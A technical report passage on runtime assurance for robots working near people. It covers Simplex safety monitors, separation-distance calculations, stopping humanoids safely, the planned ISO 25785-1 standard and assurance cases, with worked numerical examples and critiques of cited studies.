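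*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a monitor works the same way whatever produces the commands. A supplier can therefore retrain the controller without anyone having to reverify the monitor, and a larger controller doesn't make the monitor harder to verify.

The untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and, without needing information about why the pilot had stopped flying, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

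### From factory upgrades to an aircraft standard

The design, called Simplex, began as a way to upgrade industrial software without shutting down the plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Critical plants often ran the same software on several computers and followed the majority. With three computers, installing better software on one had no effect because the other two outvoted it. Installing it on two was risky because any error would then win the vote. Simplex instead let new software run the plant as long as the plant stayed within safe limits. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members inserted errors into its control software. According to Sha and colleagues, such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

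In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, so a simple program can check the output of a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify. With that check in place, the fast program is safe to use if a slow but verified program takes over when the output is wrong or late.

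There is often no way to check whether a robot command is correct, but a Simplex monitor only has to determine whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler backup can handle. The backup uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

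The standards organisation ASTM turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft, and its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes four trusted components around the untrusted function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

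F3269 doesn't apply to factory robots, but two of the rules that Nagarajan and colleagues describe are useful for them. First, the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed on its own. On the aisle robot, the monitor, the switch and the controlled stop would therefore all have to support grade d. Second, for every condition in which the untrusted function may operate, the designer must either provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe, or exclude that condition. If the aisle robot has no scanner at the back, for example, the learned controller must not be allowed to reverse it.

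### One control cycle of the aisle robot

A monitor that only checks whether the robot is too close at this moment will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to work out how much distance the robot and the person would use up before the robot stood still, and accept a command only if

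d ≥ K × (R + v/a) + v × R + v²/(2a) + M

Here d is the measured separation, K is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, a is the deceleration its brakes can guarantee, R is the delay before braking starts and M is an allowance for measurement errors and reach. The monitor sets v to the higher of the proposed and current speeds. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding formula from ISO/TS 15066, which likewise adds up the person's movement, the robot's movement before and during braking, and several allowances.

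The delay R must include the length of a control cycle. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond. An accepted command runs for 0.1 seconds before the monitor can reject the next one, so R is 0.2 seconds. The other values are 1.6 metres per second for K, 1.5 metres per second squared for a, and 0.2 metres for M.

| Distance, in metres | At 1.5 metres per second | At 0.75 metres per second |
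|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot until it stops | 1.92 | 1.12 |
| Robot travels before braking | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Allowance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Required separation | 3.17 | 1.66 |

The learned controller proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second, and the scanner measures a worker 3.5 metres away. The monitor accepts the command because the gap is more than 3.17 metres. The worker is walking towards the robot, and the gap shrinks by 0.31 metres in each cycle. In the next cycle it is 3.19 metres, and the monitor accepts the same command. In the cycle after that it is 2.88 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and starts the controlled stop. The gap shrinks by another 0.31 metres before the brakes act and by 2.35 metres during braking, so the robot stops 0.22 metres from the worker.

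If the designer had left the cycle out of R, the required separation would have been 2.86 metres. The monitor would have accepted the command at 2.88 metres, and the platform would still have been moving slightly when it reached the worker.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the separation reached 3.17 metres, a worker standing at about that distance could make the robot start and stop repeatedly. The integrator could set a higher restart threshold, such as 3.5 metres.

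A control barrier function replaces the switch with a continuous correction. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, which here is the measured separation minus the required separation. At every moment, the filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 2 per second, a surplus of 1 metre may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and a surplus of zero may not shrink at all. With a worker walking towards it, the aisle robot at full speed would begin to slow down about 4.7 metres away. It would never have to brake harder than about 1.4 metres per second every second, which is within the brakes' capacity. The ride is smoother, but the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, so engineers have more software to verify than a single comparison.

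### A safety monitor for a nuclear inspection robot

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes two ways to prevent collisions for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. In the simpler design, whiskers around the robot press small switches on contact and cut the power to its propellers. In the other, a program made of explicit rules steers the robot away from obstacles, and engineers mathematically prove properties of those rules. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers now. Operators will need suitable programming languages and verification tools before they can use the rule-based program.

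In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built and tested a small rule-based monitor on a four-wheeled robot programmed for nuclear inspection. The monitor's only rule is to stop the robot when the lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They used a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program, to prove that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a model of the software that passes commands to the wheels sends only zero-speed commands after a stop request. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they moved an obstacle, such as a cone or barrel, into its way.

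The proofs cover the program's logic but not the physics. "Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker can't express one, and a program can register that the robot has stopped while the wheels are still turning. The rule also doesn't account for speed. With the aisle robot's brakes, a platform could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving slower than about 0.4 metres per second, even with no delay. An integrator would have to replace the fixed distance with an inequality like the one above and prove that the stop command arrives in time.

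The monitor was also less independent than the design calls for. It shared a lidar and a computer with the navigation software, so one lidar fault could give both of them bad data. Benjumea and colleagues accepted this sharing for a proof of concept. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) identifies a related weakness in the original Simplex design, which doesn't protect the plant if an operating system fault crashes the monitor.

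### An edge computer aimed at grade d

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on timing and hardware faults. Its system uses two identical low-cost computers mounted close to the robot. Each computer detects people in camera images with a neural network and produces its own safety signal. A person in the stop zone triggers a category 1 stop, while a person in the wider warning zone only slows the robot. A large language model helped turn ISO 13849-1 into conditions that a computer can check during design, but it is not used while the robot is running.

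The team timed 10,000 cycles across three scenes: one worker in plain view, one partly hidden, and a group. The average delay from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest delay observed was 58 milliseconds, which the team calls the worst case, although longer delays may be possible.

The team also introduced faults deliberately. The system detected a hung neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds, but took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the team had set a long threshold to ignore brief disturbances. The aisle robot would travel 3 metres in that time, so its safety would depend on the other computer still receiving good images. After the most serious faults, a computer needed about 40 seconds to restart, while the other one kept working.

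These results support the timing and some of the fault detection. Category 3 and performance level d remain targets, despite the term "ISO-compliant" in the paper's full title. Huang and colleagues say they do not claim full certification, and they report neither a PFHD nor the rate at which the network misses people. Using two computers protects against a breakdown in either one, but if both run the same network, they will tend to miss the same people, such as workers who are crouching.

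The inequality in their system would also be unsafe on the aisle robot. It requires a separation of at least

maximum relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

At a relative speed of 3.1 metres per second, with a delay of 58 milliseconds and a braking distance of 0.75 metres, the formula gives a separation distance of about 1.3 metres. This is too short, because the platform takes a full second to brake and a worker can walk 1.6 metres in that time. They would meet while the platform was still moving at about 0.9 metres per second. The formula includes a margin of half the braking distance, which is enough only if the person walks at no more than a quarter of the platform's initial speed.

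The error probably occurred because the team prompted the language model with ISO 13849-1, whereas the separation formulas are in ISO 13855 and ISO 10218-2. Huang and colleagues do require engineers to verify the model's output, and this example shows why.

### Where the separation measurement comes from

A verified monitor can still allow dangerous motion if the measured separation is wrong. For example, if a neural network measures the separation and misses a worker 2 metres away, the monitor detects nobody within 3.17 metres and allows full speed. The robot's safety therefore also depends on the network's miss rate.

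Integrators usually measure the separation with a safety-rated laser scanner. Svarny and colleagues point out that a scanner detects only that something of a certain size has entered a zone. In their own experiment, they used a depth camera and a neural network to locate the head, arms and hips of a person beside a robot arm. This let them treat a hand near the robot differently from a head, but neither the camera nor the software that used it was safety-rated.

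A robot can use a learned sensor alongside a conventional one if the learned sensor can only add caution. Anderson and Dennis made no safety claim for their pond robot's learned image classifier. They added an independent sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, and either one could trigger the avoidance action. On the aisle robot, a false alarm from the network would cause a delay of a few seconds, and the scanner would still give its usual protection if the network missed something.

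This arrangement still does not protect the worker who leans through the rack above the scanner's beam, because only the unrated network could detect them. Sensors on the arm could also detect them. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates that a commercial arm that stops in a tenth of a second needs a separation of about 0.24 metres, before allowances for the sensor's uncertainty and for how far a person can reach in before detection. Short-range sensors can cover this distance, but they must reach the required performance level like any other part of the safety function.

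No sensor on the robot can detect a worker hidden behind a shelf. The monitor can allow for this by limiting the robot's speed as if a person were about to step out from the edge of the scanner's view. If the scanner can see only 1.7 metres ahead at a blind corner, the robot may pass at 0.75 metres per second but not at 1.5.

### The cost of frequent stops

Frequent safety stops limit how much work a robot can do. In simulation, Benjumea and colleagues' monitor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep it away from obstacles, and the monitor still triggered several more times. Frequent stops can also make the robot less safe. Anderson and Dennis warn that they wear out components and encourage operators to ignore or disable the protection. Bypassed guards were already among the main causes of the American robot accidents.

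Slowing the robot down is often enough to keep a person safe. In the experiment by Svarny and colleagues, the arm worked at up to 1 metre per second until a person came near, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, a speed chosen to keep any contact within the force limits. It stopped only if the person's head came too close. This arrangement performed best of those they tested.

Another method calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be by the time the robot has stopped, and lets the robot continue if the two regions don't overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can then keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away, as long as sensors continuously measure the person's posture.

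Both methods require the positions of body parts, which a zone scanner can't provide. An integrator who uses these methods to recover lost time may therefore end up relying on a learned detector again.

For the aisle robot, a lower speed limit may be the better solution. Driving at 0.75 metres per second instead of 1.5 adds 20 seconds to a trip along a 30-metre aisle, but nearly halves the separation the robot needs. If workers usually delay it by more than those 20 seconds, the slower robot may finish sooner.

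Stopping is also not always the right fallback. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot may stop near a hazard, and a legged robot may fall over. A fallback that steers the robot somewhere better is harder to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need to verify the fallback in advance by checking safety while the system runs. They proved that their architecture is safe even if neither controller has been verified. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. For the aisle robot, such a proof would still depend on the brakes and the people behaving as the model assumes.

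### Hazards that a speed limit misses

Suppose a laboratory robot hands a technician a bottle of acid instead of water. It moves slowly, keeps its distance until the handover and grips gently. Every quantity the monitor checks is within limits, but the technician may still be badly burned.

A robot can move correctly and still not do the right thing. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot told to wash a cup may complete every motion and leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Similarly, the integrator in the laboratory needs a criterion for the contents of the bottle.

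One approach is to check the plan before the robot moves. Huang and colleagues describe two systems that do this. SafeGate draws on ISO 13482 to extract safety constraints from a spoken or written instruction, and uses a logic solver to block dangerous commands. Safety Chip translates safety instructions into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and checks a language model's plans against them. For example, a rule might be that the robot must never hand over a bottle unless it has confirmed the label since picking the bottle up.

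Once the rule and the facts are in logical form, the check can be exact. Errors can still come from the translation into logic, which often needs human review, or from the facts. If a vision network reads "acid" as "water", the plan passes the check and the robot hands over the acid.

Huang and colleagues also tested networks meant to recognise unusual objects and behaviour. They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but scored 0.45 on one set of objects. The tests ran on a workstation, not on the robot's own computers. Such networks might add a useful warning, but they are far too unreliable to be the only protection.

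For identified hazards, an integrator can often replace a judgment about meaning with a check that a simple device can perform. For example, a barcode reader could compare the bottle with the order, and the gripper could stay closed unless the two match. The barcode can't show whether the right bottle has been refilled with the wrong liquid, so the laboratory also has to control who refills the bottles. Where no simple check exists, excluding the task is the right response, as the coverage rule in F3269 suggests.

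## Legged robots and the loss of the power-off safe state

A controlled stop is a good fallback for the aisle robot because its wheels hold it up even when the motors have no power. Suppose the factory also buys a two-legged version to move boxes upstairs. If the safety system cuts the power while this robot is walking, its joints go slack and it falls, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop.

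*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If such a robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules, compared with 340 for the loaded aisle robot at full speed. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride can topple.

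A balancing robot is safe only while it actively keeps its balance, which requires working sensors, motors, a computer and a balance controller. In many recent humanoids that controller is a neural network trained in simulation, so the safe state depends on a learned component. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. The usual methods for certifying a stop assume a fail-passive machine, meaning one that becomes safe when its power fails.

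### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Ding and colleagues surrounded a humanoid robot with conventional safety equipment to find out how much of its stopping process engineers can certify today. The robot, a small Chinese model called the Unitree G1, picked up and put down a one-inch cube at two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter of the 3-metre by 1.5-metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

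When a person or the robot interrupts the curtain, or someone presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller outside the cell sends a stop message over a wireless safety link. Software on the robot's computer receives the message and commands the walking controller to stand still. The robot can't resume until an operator resets the system. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot stops. The robot also had a lidar that stopped it near obstacles, but the team left the lidar out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability.

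| Step | Time in milliseconds | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Configuration |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 | Measurement |
| Wireless link delivers the message | 30–39; watchdog limit 192 | Measurement; configuration |
| Robot receives and processes the message | 5–20 | Measurement |
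| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 | Measurement from video |

With the normal wireless delay, the longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, which the team rounds to 1.1. The steps before the robot begins stopping take at most 0.12 seconds, so faster electronics would barely reduce the total. If the link fails just as someone enters, the robot may wait for the full watchdog limit, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds.

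The team tested this kind of failure by cutting communication in four ways, three times each, while the robot was moving: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest trial took longer than 1.1 seconds, so a designer should use at least the longer total. The trials show that the mechanism works, but twelve are too few to establish that falls are rare, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing them all.

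Ding and colleagues left several measurements to a follow-up study, including the robot's stopping distance at different speeds, how often false alarms interrupt its work, and how much data loss the wireless link can tolerate. They also planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, such as someone entering while the robot is picking up the cube, but reported no fall rates for them.

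### Why a stop in mid-step takes longer

How long the robot takes to stop depends partly on where its feet are. With both feet on the ground and one ahead of the other, it has a long base to brake against. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first.

Engineers describe this with the capture point, the spot where a robot has to place its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model of walking, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, the capture point lies ahead of the centre of mass by

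v × √(h/g)

where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the capture point is 0.3 metres ahead. If the toes of the standing foot reach only 0.12 metres ahead, the robot can't stop on that foot and has to take another step. It can stop without stepping only below about 0.4 metres per second.

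A load can reduce this limit. If a 66-kilogram robot holds a 10-kilogram box 0.4 metres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 5 centimetres. The limit then falls to just over 0.2 metres per second unless the robot leans back.

In the same model, braking too hard can make the robot fall. With its toes 0.12 metres ahead of its centre of mass, the unloaded robot can decelerate at no more than 1.3 m/s² before it pivots over its toes. Stronger brakes usually make a wheeled platform safer, but Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid has to stop as quickly as possible without exceeding what its balance controller can recover from.

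### How much space the stop needs

With a stopping time of 1.1 seconds and the same walking speed and allowance as for the fixed arm, the separation formula for light curtains gives

S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres

The fixed arm needed only 866 millimetres. If the light curtain runs along the 3-metre side of the G1's cell, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, so the curtain would have to stand about 0.4 metres outside the opening even if the robot stayed at the far edge. If the curtain closes a 1.5-metre side instead, the robot can use only the 1.1 metres of the cell farthest from it.

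This still assumes that the robot does not approach the curtain. If it walks towards the opening at 0.5 metres per second until it stops, it covers another 0.55 metres, which increases the distance to 2.44 metres. With the longer response time of 1.27 seconds, the distance is about 2.8 metres, nearly the full length of the cell. Ding and colleagues limit the robot's speed and choose its stations to keep this movement small.

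The robot may also fall while stopping. Prather and Keller describe a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed rule. For the average humanoid, the zone would be almost 3.3 metres across even at a standstill, so it would not fit inside this cell.

### Why the whole stop has no PFHD

The humanoid cell relies on the robot's wireless receiver, computer and balance controller in place of the contactors that cut the power in the Siemens emergency stop. Ding and colleagues have no PFHD values for these parts, so they can't calculate a total for the whole stop.

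The missing figure would be hard to supply. The robot's computer is ordinary hardware without a safety rating, and the balance controller is the manufacturer's proprietary software. Even full access to both would not solve a problem that Prather and Keller describe. Loss of balance depends on what the robot is doing and on its surroundings, so an hourly failure rate describes it poorly. The same controller might recover easily on a dry floor and fall on a loose cable.

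Even rare falls would be too frequent for the usual grades. Suppose the robot stops ten times in an eight-hour shift, mostly because of false alarms, and falls once in 10,000 stops. That is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ falls per hour, 125 times the upper limit for grade d. Not every fall would hurt someone, but to count on this, a designer would need evidence that people stay out of the way.

Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a grade for the complete system. They also have not yet calculated a PFHD for the curtain and the external controller in this cell, although established methods would allow it. Their experiment is most useful for showing that the uncertainty begins where the stop command reaches the robot, so a better curtain or a second safety controller would not provide the figure missing for the complete system.

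### Sitting down before the power goes off

A balanced halt is also hard to fit into the existing stop categories. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to stop category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. Staying upright under power is closer to category 2, which the rules don't allow for an emergency stop.

A robot can avoid this conflict by moving into a pose that it can hold without power, such as sitting. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a category 1 stop, in which Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. The newer Digit 5 can stop or sit when people come near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

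Once the robot is sitting, a power cut can no longer topple it, but it needs a working balance controller until then. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without the barriers that earlier models required, and the robot relies on AI and new sensors to recognise when people are close. Its safety case therefore has to address both missed detections and failed stops.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

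If some moments are worse than others for stopping, a monitor could warn the robot before it reaches one. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to give this warning. Three members of the Siemens team took part.

The researchers call a robot's state safely stoppable if a fixed stop controller is likely enough to bring the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint on the way. To collect training examples, they recorded a G1 robot taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and releasing it. They then reproduced moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered the stop and noted whether it succeeded. From these examples, a network learned to predict whether a stop would succeed from a given state.

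Most moments are easy to classify, so the team took more samples where earlier versions of the network had made mistakes. With 7,339 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states in simulation. Evenly spaced sampling needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2%.

| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
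| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

At its most cautious setting, the monitor would raise a false alarm in 38% of the states from which the robot could stop safely. For the real runs, the team recorded the physical robot's movements but used simulated stops to decide which states were safe to stop from. The results therefore show that the monitor can handle real sensor data, but not how often the real robot would stay upright when stopped.

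The stop controller also needs improvement. When the team sampled moments evenly across the task, the robot could not stop safely from more than a quarter of them. In most of these cases, its legs were still and its upper body hit something as its arms moved to the stopping pose, because the stop controller had no information about nearby objects. The monitor therefore learned more about arm collisions than about balance. A stop controller that kept the arms clear of the conveyor might prevent many of these failures without any prediction.

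The monitor also recognised a smaller share of unstoppable states, 74.7% instead of 88.8%, when the team raised the simulated friction beyond the usual range. A foot that would normally slip a little gripped the floor instead, so the robot was more likely to tip over. A new floor coating could have the same effect on the legged aisle robot.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unstoppable states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, but this doesn't follow. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 system to fail on up to 1% of demands if its safety function is needed only about once a year. A robot at a busy conveyor needs its monitor far more often, so the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot approached an unstoppable state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of them, it would fail dangerously 6,200 times as often as the limit allows. The 99% figure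 also doesn't account for hardware faults or the quality of the software development. Ding and colleagues conclude more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't by itself support a certifiable figure.

### What the IEEE study group recommends

The IEEE group had over 60 members, according to The Robot Report, and focused on stability, classification and human interaction. On stability, Prather and Keller found no published method for testing a humanoid's balance functions. They propose tests in which the robot stands while someone pushes it, walks on uneven ground, carries different loads and recovers from a fall. Testers would record results such as the largest push the robot withstands, and standards could then set minimum values for each kind of workplace.

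The group acknowledges that tests cannot cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance. It therefore also wants stability measures that a robot can calculate while working, so that the robot can change its plan before losing its balance. Because some falls will still happen, the group suggests soft contact surfaces, airbags and overhead supports in hazardous areas.

The group recommends classifying all robots by what they can do and where they work. It decided not to define "humanoid" because any definition would be too narrow or too broad to be useful. One of its example classification scales describes how a robot reacts to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

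| Level | Reaction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to all components is cut immediately |
| 1 | Brakes take energy out of the movement |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | The robot always moves in such a way that a failure or power loss won't endanger anyone nearby |

The G1's balanced halt doesn't fit any of these levels exactly. Level 4 comes closest to restoring a fail-passive machine, because the robot would fall away from people even if every component failed at once. Level 4 would also rule out much useful work. A robot that leans forward to hand someone a box could fall on them, so it would have to put the box on a table and step back.

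Prather and Keller warn that a human-like body leads people to expect more intelligence and understanding than the robot has. Someone who trusts it too much may stand close enough to be hit if it falls. They add that existing limits on contact force were developed for robot arms and that nobody knows how to apply them to a whole humanoid. The current rules for robots that work with people do not cover, for instance, helping an elderly person out of bed.

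### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is meant to become the first international safety standard for legged robots in industry. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains that it is needed because the industrial truck standard excludes balancing robots, and neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fills the gap. The American standard R15.08-1 doesn't exclude legged robots, but Prather and Keller found that its stability checks cover only whether a load could tip the robot over.

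The draft ISO standard covers balancing robots with two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* says the standard will address all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, expects it to set criteria for assessing risk, operating safely and working alongside people.

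Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the working group wants to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This is sensible while designs are changing quickly, but the outcomes need to be measurable. A requirement that a robot "remain stable" would leave each manufacturer to decide how hard a push the robot should withstand. The IEEE group's tests could supply values for such requirements if committees agree on them in time.

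ISO 25785-1 won't cover robots in homes, shops or streets. For those settings, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, but the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 doesn't address self-balancing robots. ISO 25785-1 also excludes hazards related to nuclear sites, explosive atmospheres and underground use. An operator who sends a four-legged robot to inspect a nuclear store could still use ISO 25785-1 to assess falls, but would have to consider separately whether radiation might disrupt the balance computer.

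Comments on a working draft closed on 21 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around July 2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists the corresponding European project as starting on 9 January 2026. As of mid-June 2026, the two main ballots were still to come.

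Manufacturers are shipping humanoid robots before the standard is finished. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. Even after ISO publishes Part 1, companies that install these robots will need Part 2, which ISO plans to develop separately to cover integration into a particular workplace.

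## Assurance cases and what regulators ask to see

The integrator of the legged aisle robot can't show that the robot conforms to ISO 25785-1, because ISO hasn't published that standard yet. Standards cover the wheeled version's scanner and brakes, but none sets a miss rate for its person detector. Someone still has to decide whether either robot may work near people. To support that decision, the integrator can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when safety is the only property at issue.

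When an integrator follows a standard, a committee has already done much of the reasoning. The committee behind ISO 10218-1 decided that grade d is enough for most robots, so the integrator only has to show that the stop reaches grade d. In an assurance case, the integrator also has to explain why the evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats this as the defining feature of a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is acceptable rather than a checklist of good practices the developer followed.

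*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require safety cases. In aviation, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a NASA report called them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them.

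### A small case for the person detector

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with a different shape for each part of the argument. The table below presents the same parts for an aisle robot that relies on its camera network alone to stop for crouching workers. The claim uses the limit of one miss in 375,000 encounters that followed from grade d. The test results are invented.

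| Part | Purpose | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the reader should accept | The detector misses at most one crouching worker in 375,000 |
| Context | States where the claim applies | The main aisle of one warehouse, with the lights on, a dry floor and a speed of at most 1.5 metres per second |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | The camera takes three pictures of a worker before the platform has to brake. One detection is enough to stop it, so all three have to fail |
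| Evidence | Supplies the facts | In 20,000 test pictures of crouching workers, the detector missed 200, or 1% |
| Assumptions | State what the writer takes as true | Misses in successive pictures are independent, and the test pictures resemble what the robot will meet |

If both assumptions hold, the chance of three misses is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is well within the limit.

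The first assumption is almost certainly false. The pictures are a tenth of a second apart and show the same worker in the same dark overalls under the same light, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next. If one miss raises the chance of missing the worker in the next picture to 50%, the chance of three misses is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. That is more than 900 times the limit, so the test results no longer support the claim, even though they are still correct.

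Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, and it can also apply to the evidence. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a model's accuracy on a test set can make people overconfident, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. If the team took all 20,000 pictures in June, the 1% figure doesn't cover low winter sun through the loading door.

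The integrator could answer the first doubt by recording whole encounters and counting how often the detector misses a worker in all three pictures. This would take far more recordings, because such misses are much rarer. It may be easier to change the claim so that a laser scanner stops the platform and the detector only adds caution. The argument would then rest mainly on the scanner's PFHD and on tests showing that its beam reaches a crouching worker.

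Nobody can write a detailed safety argument for every situation at once, so it makes sense to start with the most dangerous one. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) does this for a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. Earlier analysis had found that the risk is greatest when the robot moves between rows and a person approaches unnoticed from the side, so the paper models the probability that the robot detects the person too late to act.

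### What six British bodies asked for

On 2 September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and engineers at the University of Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. They came from the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. CRADLE, a research centre that the university runs with the engineering company Amentum, hosted the meeting.

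Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report the answers to three questions:

- What makes it hard to assure the safety of an autonomous robot?
- What evidence should an assurance case for such a robot contain?
- Should the case differ from one for a system that people operate and, if so, how?

The six bodies gave talks on the first two questions. Smaller groups then discussed all three, using four examples.

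| Example | Robot and task | Points for the assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | A wheeled robot looks for landslips and overgrown vegetation beside the track | Keeping off the operational railway; trespassers and theft; high-integrity collision avoidance |
| Nuclear | A small wheeled robot photographs a room containing radioactive material | Mapping errors that cause missed inspections; failures with nobody there to help; battery disposal |
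| Underwater | Two robots photograph and pinch the poles of a pier to check their condition | Unpredictable water conditions; reliable sensor data; steady performance over repeated tasks |
| Drone | An aircraft patrols set points, finds fires and sprays them | Unsafe decisions as well as technical faults; safe interaction with people; cybersecurity |

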